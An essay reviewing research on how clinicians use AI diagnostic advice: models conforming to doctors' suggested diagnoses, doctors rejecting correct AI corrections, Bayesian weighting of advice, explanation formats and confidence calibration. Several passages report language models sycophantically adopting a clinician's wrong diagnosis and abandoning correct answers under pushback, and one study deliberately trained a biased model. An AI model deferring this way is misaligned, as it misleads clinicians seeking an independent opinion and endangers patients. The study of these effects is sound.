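A doctor who consults a language model often tells it what she suspects. She might describe a breathless patient and ask whether this could be a pulmonary embolism. The model builds on that suggestion and lists findings that support that diagnosis. She reads the answer as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although her own question helped to produce it. The model's errors are now linked to hers, even if they would have been independent without the hint.

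Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 configurations and ran each case 20 times. Each model first used the case alone to produce a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

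The share of the models' lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the expert's reasoning was attached. The correct diagnosis appeared 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Copying could account for much of this gain, since the expert's list always contained the right answer. When the researchers attached a list that lacked the right answer, the models included that answer 5.4 points less often than they did alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. More reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's drop from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4.

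Models are also swayed more by a wrong diagnosis when it is attributed to clinicians. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models reach a diagnosis from a full case, then told them that other people favoured a particular wrong one. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower when those people were described as experienced clinicians than when they were described as neighbours without medical training. In a stricter check on GPT-5-mini, where only the description of the source changed, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. It is generally reasonable to trust clinicians more than neighbours, but a doctor who wants a second opinion needs an assessment of the evidence that doesn't depend on her status.

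*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) found a similar effect in five commercial chatbots. Their accuracy on 200 cases ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% with a neutral prompt, but fell to between 28.5% and 44.0% when the prompt attributed a plausible wrong diagnosis to a specialist. The chatbots' stated confidence was no lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so a doctor could not have used it to spot the errors. The optional reasoning modes were off, and most of the models in *ROUNDS* were small or open, so the best current systems may do better.

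Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis in 100% of cases when the clinician argued for the right one, and from a right diagnosis in 97% of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. By Bayes' rule, a switch by GPT-4o multiplies the odds that the clinician is right by about 1.03, so it is almost no evidence. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of the first kind of case and 6% to 7% of the second, so a switch would multiply the odds by roughly four. However, it kept its wrong diagnosis in most cases when the clinician was right.

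Doctors can weaken the loop by changing what they type. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, three models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the clinician's most dangerous suggestions. For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering one's own reasoning. Doctors can still record their own judgement first if they keep it out of the prompt.

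Leaving out the suspected disease doesn't make a prompt neutral, because the doctor also chooses which findings to include. If she already believes the patient has a clot, she may not mention the cough. The experiments gave the models complete case descriptions, so they didn't test this selection, and the effect could be larger in practice.

### When AI widens the search

AI can also bring up a diagnosis that the doctor has missed. Lopez and colleagues found that models often did this even when the prompt was misleading. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, GPT-5 without extra reasoning still included it in 65.1% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 67.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 73.7%. The cases were difficult but published, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

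Trials with real physicians have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, and a later trial that found a modest improvement in patient care tasks. The gains in Everett and colleagues' clinician-first group are consistent with the model having added good ideas, but the scores don't measure how many conditions the physicians considered.

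A doctor has to read past the first entry to benefit from a wider list of diagnoses. After misleading input, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs and included it somewhere in its list about twice as often.

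## Rejecting correct advice

A correct AI diagnosis helps the patient only if the clinician accepts it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians missed more than a third of the language model's corrections. Clinicians may miss such corrections because they distrust algorithms or trust their own reading too much. They may also have reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, such as concern about what their colleagues will think.

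### Aversion, overconfidence and appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A radiologist with this bias might dismiss the AI's mark on a lung scan but look again if a colleague pointed to the same spot.

An overconfident radiologist overestimates how often her own readings are right, so she might dismiss the colleague's advice too. If she believes she is right about 95% of such scans but is really right about 75%, contrary advice will usually look to her like the adviser's mistake.

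Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, is the tendency to give advice extra weight because it comes from an algorithm. It should mostly lead to harmful switches, but it can also cause a missed correction if the clinician's initial wrong answer came from an algorithm. For example, a doctor who took her diagnosis from a chatbot may stick to it when the hospital's own software correctly contradicts it.

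Researchers can distinguish aversion from appreciation by giving everyone the same advice and randomly labeling it as coming from an AI or a colleague. If participants rely on the advice less when it is labeled as AI, that would indicate aversion, and relying on it more would indicate appreciation. Participants also need to know how accurate each adviser is, because it is reasonable to discount an unfamiliar tool. To detect overconfidence, researchers can ask clinicians how likely they are to be right before showing them any advice, and compare these estimates with how often they are right.

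*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment of the first kind by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all of the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label. Most studies of clinicians using AI have no human adviser for comparison, so researchers can count missed corrections but can't attribute them to aversion.

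### Endoscopists who disregarded a correct AI

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can develop into cancer. Early signs of this cancer are hard to see, even for specialists. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists from 12 centres in four countries judged 96 videos with and without AI. The AI laid a heatmap over suspicious tissue. Pathologists had confirmed that 51 of the videos showed neoplasia, meaning cancer or the abnormal growth that can precede it.

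Each endoscopist judged half of the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the opposite order. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, or 47 per endoscopist, presumably from the half they judged without AI first.

| Before the endoscopist saw the AI's output | Decisions | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 11 |
| Only the endoscopist right | 70 | 20 harmful switches |
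| Only the AI right | 240 | 154 missed corrections |
| Both wrong | 84 | 79 |
| Total | 1,034 | 264 |

Roser and colleagues report that endoscopists disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. This figure is the sum of the 154 missed corrections and the 11 errors in the table's first row, divided by all 1,034 decisions. Endoscopists missed the correction in 64% of the 240 decisions where the AI could have corrected them, compared with 36% in the dermatology experiment.

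Roser and colleagues also report that 11 of 122 decision changes (9%) went from right to wrong even though the AI was correct. The abstract describes this as 9% of initially correct diagnoses, but 11 is less than 2% of those. Roser and colleagues attribute the 11 changes to algorithm aversion, which is a strange explanation because the endoscopists had already reached the same answer as the AI. The endoscopists may have changed their minds on a second viewing, as they also did in five cases where they moved from a wrong answer to the right one against the AI's advice.

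The paper's claim that experts were especially averse rests on the same 11 changes, of which experts made 5 and non-experts made 6. When the AI was right, experts made 21 changes in total and non-experts made 76, and the reported p-value of 0.042 matches a comparison of 5 out of 21 with 6 out of 76. A more direct measure is how often each group kept an error that the AI could have corrected. Experts kept 41 of 57 (72%) and non-experts kept 113 of 183 (62%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group sizes are also unclear, because the paper reports four experts and 18 non-experts, but the experts' 282 decisions are as many as six people would have made.

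Overconfidence is a plausible alternative explanation. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, but without AI they were only slightly more accurate (71% compared with 68%). With AI, experts were right 74% of the time and non-experts 75%. However, the endoscopists rated their confidence from 0 to 9, and these ratings don't correspond to set percentages of correct answers, so the experts may have been overconfident or the non-experts underconfident.

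The 16 endoscopists who answered a survey afterwards did not obviously dislike the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the trustworthiness of its predictions at 3.81 for harmless tissue and 3.44 for neoplasia. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Some may have reacted to a flickering heatmap. A steady heatmap accompanied 82% of successful corrections and only 38% of changes from right to wrong, so flickering was a sensible reason for caution.

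The endoscopists made 770 correct decisions (74%) with the AI's help, but would have made 880 (85%) if they had always followed its advice. Roser and colleagues estimate that always following the AI would have corrected about 16% more cases. This estimate leaves out 55 decisions in which endoscopists were right to reject the AI's advice, and subtracting them reduces the gain to about 11%. About half of the videos showed neoplasia, a far higher proportion than endoscopists see in routine practice, where the AI's accuracy could be different.

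There is some evidence that clinicians also reject correct advice in routine care. Goldsmith-Pinkham compared radiologists' disagreements with the pulmonary embolism software with later scans of the same patients. The later scans supported the radiologists' readings more often when they had diagnosed a clot that the software missed than when they had dismissed one it flagged. Some of the dismissed flags were therefore probably correct, although not every patient has a later scan and clots can dissolve between scans.

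### Combining two opinions in log odds

To show that clinicians give an AI's advice too little weight, researchers need to know how much weight it should get. For the probability of a disease, they can use Bayes' rule to work this out, but not the formula for weighting two numerical estimates.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 radiologists with this standard. The work was first published in 2023 and used CheXpert, a chest X-ray model from 2019, so its results on the AI's accuracy are out of date. Radiologists estimated the probability that an X-ray showed each of several abnormalities, sometimes with the AI's probability and sometimes without. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. The AI agreed with these answers more closely than 78% of the participants did. When participants saw the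 AI's probabilities, their estimates moved closer to them but were no more accurate on average.

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so in logarithms the two pieces of evidence add up. Agarwal and colleagues put a weight on each:

log odds with AI = *d* × log odds from her own reading + *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output

The likelihood ratio is how common that output is in patients with the disease, divided by how common the output is in patients without the disease. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. In the best-fitting model, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26.

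Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI then gives a high score that is 12 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If this evidence is independent of hers, the odds become 12 to 9, a chance of 57%. With the estimated weights, she arrives at only 22%. Decisions in the experiment implied that radiologists typically recommended treatment or follow-up when the chance of disease was above about one third. At 22%, she would recommend neither, and if the patient has pneumonia, she would miss it despite the AI's correct advice.

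But she and the AI have looked at the same X-ray. Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look as clear to her as this one, the AI's high score is only 3 times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. Her judgement then already reflects much of what the AI detected, and the right answer is 25%.

| | Log odds from her reading | Contribution of the AI | Total | Chance of pneumonia |
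|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if the evidence is independent | −2.2 | +2.5 | +0.3 | 57% |
| Radiologists' estimated weights | −1.9 | +0.6 | −1.3 | 22% |
| Correct if the evidence overlaps | −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.1 | 25% |

When the evidence overlaps, her 22% is nearly correct, but only because two mistakes cancel out. She treated the AI's score as entirely new evidence, but gave it about a quarter of the weight that new evidence would deserve. Agarwal and colleagues found both mistakes in their data.

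The mistakes don't always cancel. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI puts this patient's risk at 30%. On its own, that score is a reason for concern. But the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives much higher scores when such a shadow is the abnormality, so a score of 30% should lower her estimate. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead.

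The AI's score pointed in the wrong direction in this way in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings AI assistance increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. It reduced the error by 9.5 points in the quarter of readings where the theory predicted a clear benefit. In the remaining half, where the theory made no clear prediction, the error rose by 3.2 points. As a result, the overall average hardly changed.

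Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI's advice would not by itself have made radiologists perform worse, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm required another mistake, which here was ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows in theory that an informative AI can make decisions worse if people misjudge how much its evidence depends on the same information as theirs.

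The low weight radiologists gave the AI does not establish algorithm aversion either, because the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which people also gave too little weight to information from other people. Not knowing how accurate the AI was does not fully explain the low weight, because the radiologists had received performance figures and 50 example cases. Only 16% of those who answered a closing survey considered the AI inaccurate.

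It is also unclear whether a single weight describes how people use advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 US residents judge whether people in photographs were over 21, then revise their answers after seeing an AI's verdict. Participants barely changed their answers when the AI confirmed a confident judgement, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The log-odds formula predicts relatively small shifts in probability when someone starts out nearly certain, and two other models fitted the data better. The participants were laypeople who saw a verdict without a probability, so radiologists may behave differently. Still, the 0.26 could be an average of weights that differ greatly between cases where a radiologist is sure and cases where she is not.

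### Which clinicians gain from AI

About 48% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment became more accurate with AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether hospitals could identify such radiologists in advance, using data on 140 participants from the same experiment and 15 types of abnormality. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain.

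Unaided accuracy also failed to predict how much radiologists gained from the AI when Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and gain on different cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but this was due to chance variation between readings, which also affects the tumour-percentage experiment. The AI's errors were a better predictor, since radiologists gained less where its estimates were further from the reference answers.

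Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Martin (2026), in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI. This would make sense if overconfidence causes radiologists to reject the AI's corrections, because those who know which of their readings are doubtful would also know when to consider its advice.

In a meta-analysis of fracture diagnosis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, senior clinicians using AI performed better than junior clinicians using AI, after adjustment for the type of scan. This compares only their final performance, so it doesn't show which group improved more or rejected more good advice.

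### Reputation, liability and the memory of an error

A clinician may believe that the AI is right and still have reasons not to follow it, such as how colleagues will judge them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins each read one of three versions of a text about a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the physician's clinical skills scored 5.93 if the text mentioned no AI, 4.99 if the physician used generative AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 if the physician used it as the main tool for making it. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern.

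The same participants considered generative AI useful for accurate assessments (average rating 4.30), and more useful if a hospital had customised it (4.96), but they still thought less of a colleague who relied on it. Patients may also think less of doctors who use AI. The Rural Health Information Center's *Doctors Who Use AI Perceived Less Favorably, Survey Suggests* (2025) reports that 1,276 US adults saw fictional advertisements for family doctors and rated those who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic.

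A doctor who expects such judgements has an incentive to consult AI less often, or to avoid visibly changing a decision because of it. She is not biased if she predicts her colleagues' reactions correctly, but her caution may harm the patient. Yang and colleagues did not test whether clinicians reject correct advice for this reason. They invited about 4,000 people at one health system in August and September 2024, and those who replied may not be typical. Attitudes may also have changed as generative AI has become more common.

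Fear of liability can push clinicians to reject an AI's advice or to follow it. *Aligning incentives* (Li, Navathe and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that warns an obstetrician that a patient is at risk of depression around the time of birth. If the clinic has no service to refer her to, the warning may seem to create a legal risk without offering a way to help, and following it up takes time that nobody pays for. But the AI could also protect the obstetrician from a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis. These are arguments rather than measured effects, but they explain why a clinician might ignore a warning she believes.

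Agarwal and colleagues checked one version of the liability explanation, in which radiologists worried about lawsuits raise their estimates when the AI reports a high risk but refuse to lower them when it reports a low one. The radiologists in the study did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. But these were old cases and no radiologist could be sued over them, so real liability might have a stronger effect.

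Memory of a visible AI error is harder to classify, because an error is evidence about the tool and a clinician should take it into account. If the AI was right in 180 of its last 200 cases, one more error lowers its record from 90.0% to 89.6%. A clinician who then disregards its advice is overreacting, unless the error revealed a more general fault. Software that mistakes a surgical clip for a tumour will probably do so again in the next patient with a clip, so a clinician has good reason to distrust it in those patients.

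*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. This looks like aversion to machines, though it could be partly reasonable if machine errors are more likely to recur. In that case, the extra distrust should apply only to cases similar to the ones the machine got wrong.

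### The cost of teaching only suspicion

Training that warns clinicians about automation bias may make them reject more AI advice, both correct and incorrect. Suppose a course had made the endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study half as likely to change their answer when the AI contradicted them, whether or not the AI was right. Harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, would have fallen from 20 to 10. But accepted corrections would also have fallen, from 86 to 43, and missed corrections would have risen from 154 to 197. The endoscopists would have made 33 fewer correct decisions overall, yet a hospital that counted only harmful switches would have seen an improvement.

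Whether general suspicion of AI advice helps or harms decisions depends on the tool. In that study, the AI was right and the endoscopist wrong in 240 decisions, and the reverse was true in 70, so general suspicion could have led to the loss of many more correct decisions than it added. With a poor AI, the numbers could be reversed. The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do, because overlooking a cancer is usually worse than taking an unnecessary tissue sample.

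*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* contains a small example of the trade-off. Its percentages imply that when the AI was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right in 4 of 6 decisions and trainees in none of 4. When the AI was right, fully trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 decisions and trainees in 11 of 16. We would expect this pattern if the fully trained clinicians were more sceptical of all advice, but there were very few decisions, and the study did not record unaided answers first.

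The endoscopists accepted 36% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 29% of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. A course that lowered both figures equally would make them less willing to accept advice but no better at judging whether it was correct. Trials of training therefore need cases where the AI is right and the clinician is likely to be wrong, as well as cases with seeded errors.

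## How wording, explanations and confidence displays change reliance

AI software can present the same result to a clinician as an order, a description or a number. Suppose it estimates that a feverish patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The screen could show "give antibiotics", "high risk of sepsis" or "30%". A description leaves the doctor more to decide than an order does, and a number leaves the most.

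To turn 30% into an order, someone has to compare the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have sepsis (*H*) with the benefit of treating one who does (*B*). Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above

*H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit of antibiotics is four times the harm, this threshold is 20% and the patient should get them. For a patient who tolerates the drug badly, the benefit may be only twice the harm. The threshold is then 33%, and the same instruction to treat would be a mistake. The label "high risk" also depends on a cutoff that someone chose, but it leaves the choice of treatment open.

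*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that recommendations presuppose value judgements. Descriptions leave more of these judgements to the clinician, but they aren't neutral. For example, a screen that shows only the risk of sepsis draws attention to sepsis and not to the side effects of antibiotics.

A hospital can also treat the output as a reason to look at the patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, a system in which a high score prompts a nurse to review the case and escalate it if necessary. Patients got antibiotics sooner after hospitals introduced this approach, but the extra nursing review may explain this better than how the score was presented.

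### Orders and flags from a biased model

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared AI advice worded as an order with AI advice worded as a description. In 2021, the researchers asked 438 clinicians in the US and Canada to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, the clinicians chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

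One group of clinicians had no AI. Others saw advice from an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, and the rest saw advice from a version that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create this bias. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a descriptive flag for risk of violence. If the model favoured medical help, the prescriptive advice recommended it and the descriptive advice showed no flag.

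| Odds ratio for calling the police (clinicians) | No AI | Biased model, prescriptive | Biased model, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Model suggested the police, compared with medical help | | 2.82 | 0.87 |

If clinicians called the police for 20% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 28% of African-American men in the same situation. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let clinicians keep their original, unbiased judgement. The confidence intervals only partly support this. Clinicians clearly followed the biased model less when it used flags, but the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance. The difference for Muslim men is harder to attribute to chance.

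Flags may also weaken good advice. With the unbiased model, the odds ratio for following a suggestion to call the police was 2.74 with prescriptive advice and 1.57 with flags. Clinicians gave the unbiased flags some weight but ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model recommended calling the police implausibly often. They measured unequal treatment, not whether each man got the right response, so we can't tell from the results whether flags made decisions more accurate overall.

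### Explanations that expose an error or defend it

An explanation can help a clinician catch an error by showing that the AI relied on something irrelevant. If a heatmap for a pneumonia prediction highlights the patient's bones, the clinician has a reason to doubt the prediction. But if it highlights part of the lung, a wrong prediction may seem to be based on real evidence. Heatmaps don't show what the model detected in the highlighted area, so the model may still have relied on something irrelevant there.

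In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

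Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy. A clinician who sees highlighted bones still has to work out that the model may be using them to estimate age.

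Newer studies have also found little average benefit from image explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

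*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of explanation, which compared parts of an ultrasound image with images from the AI's training. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images by eye, which they do not normally do. They worked alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop could be due to chance.

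Individual responses to the explanations varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who these participants would be. Explanations slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates without increasing their trust in the AI. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so many participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on it more.

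Studies in which all the advice is correct can't show whether explanations help clinicians. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all of its diagnostic advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept any advice would have appeared just as helpful.

### Short answers, lists and reasoning steps

Language models can explain their output in sentences, which are easier to dispute than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

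| Format | AI's accuracy | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Each range covers outputs with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps help radiologists recognise the model's errors. The table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%).

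Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this removes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the AI's correctness.

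The figures for the ranked list are the most worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists see five named diagnoses as a complete set and stop considering others. If so, the list could encourage the premature closure it is meant to prevent. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases with the list, five with the short answer and four with the step-by-step answer, and these weren't all the same cases. The radiologists also didn't record their own answers before seeing the AI's, so the figures may overstate its influence.

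### Fluent text as a sign of accuracy

Readers tend to take detailed, confident and well-referenced text as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This is often sensible with human authors, because such text takes knowledge and effort to write, but a language model can produce it as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

In August 2026, Song and colleagues published a study in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, higher-quality written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour as a synovial sarcoma. Its reasons scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted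 the diagnosis.

Whether persuasive reasons help therefore depends on how often the model is right. If readers reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, better reasons would change those rates to 25% and 42%, based on the changes in odds that Song and colleagues found. GPT-5, given radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, so readers would accept about four more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones per 100 cases. GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in only 27%, so they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nine more wrong ones per 100.

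The researchers rated the quality of the reasons but did not vary it independently. A model may write better reasons when its wrong diagnosis is close to the right one, and those errors would be hard to spot whatever reasons it gave. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

Citations had a similar double effect in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, where physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer.

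| Physician's view of the citations | Accepted correct advice when wrong | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had a good reason to trust answers with apparent support, despite the 35% figure. When they saw support and only one of the two, physician or model, was right, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Without apparent support, the model was still right in 50 of 75 such cases (67%), and physicians rejected most of that correct advice. But apparent support can mislead, because a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

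The physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have rated its citations more generously. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that citations caused the harmful switches. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers, but the participants weren't experts and the researchers measured trust, not decisions.

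These cues can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education* (2026) found citations in 19 of 20 answers when the prompt asked for evidence and in 5 of 20 when it didn't. The answers were also longer when the prompt asked for evidence, at about 5,100 characters compared with 3,100. The study did not check whether the references were real. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.4 used fewer hedging words and cited guidelines more often when a patient with a brain aneurysm feared a rupture than when the patient feared treatment. A doctor who writes a leading prompt can likewise get back a confident answer that she suggested.

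No published experiment with clinicians appears to have varied the length, certainty and citations of an answer while holding its correctness fixed. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format, but the AI's accuracy changed with it. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing correct and incorrect answers with supporting sources, contradicting sources, sources that only match the topic, or no sources. Until someone runs such a test, we can't say how much of a clinician's reliance comes from the style of an answer and how much from its content.

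### When 80% confidence means 80%

A confidence display is calibrated if its percentages match how often the AI is right. Among 100 outputs displayed with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The percentage refers to the AI's answer, which is not always that the patient has the disease. If the AI is 80% confident that a patient does not have sepsis, the patient's risk of sepsis is 20%.

Calibration matters because clinicians can't check everything equally carefully. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, and a radiologist carefully rechecks every scan with a displayed confidence below 90%, finding every error in those scans and none in the rest.

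| Scans | AI is right | AI errors | Calibrated display | Overconfident display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 98% | 12 | 98% | 99% |
| 300 harder | 80% | 60 | 80% | 95% |
| 100 hardest | 60% | 40 | 60% | 75% |

With the calibrated display, she rechecks 400 scans and misses 12 errors, but with the overconfident display she rechecks only the hardest 100 and misses 72. She would expect about 21 errors from the percentages on the scans she skipped, so she also overestimates how safe her routine is. An underconfident display that showed 85% for the easy scans would instead waste her time, because she would recheck them all to find 12 errors.

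The AI's answers are equally accurate with both displays, and both displays rank the scans correctly from easy to hard. A hospital could therefore fix the problem by correcting the displayed percentages without changing the AI's answers. To discover the problem, it has to compare the displayed confidence with how often the answers are correct, because overall accuracy and the usual measures of how well a model ranks cases wouldn't reveal it. If 76 of 100 answers shown with 80% confidence were correct, the shortfall could easily be chance, but 60 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

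A confidence display can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular groups. If outputs shown at 80% confidence are right for 90 of 100 younger patients and 70 of 100 older ones, the display is calibrated overall, but its figure is too low for the younger group and too high for the older one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the calibration and false-alert rates of sepsis models can differ between hospitals and patient groups. Language models that state their confidence in words or percentages need the same calibration check, because the chatbots that Geduk and colleagues tested were no less confident when they were wrong.

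### Questions to ask of an output

A clinician can start by asking what the AI predicted. "High risk of sepsis" might mean that the patient has sepsis now, will develop it within 12 hours, or resembles patients who later received a sepsis diagnosis code. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model from Singapore whose developers identified sepsis cases from intensive care admissions and diagnosis codes. A model trained this way predicts those records, which may differ from a bedside doctor's diagnosis.

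A clinician also needs to know which patients the developers tested an AI tool on. *Mask of Truth* explains that imaging models can rely on irrelevant features that accompany a disease in their training data, and perform poorly on images from elsewhere. Good results at one hospital are therefore weak evidence that a model will work for a patient unlike those treated there.

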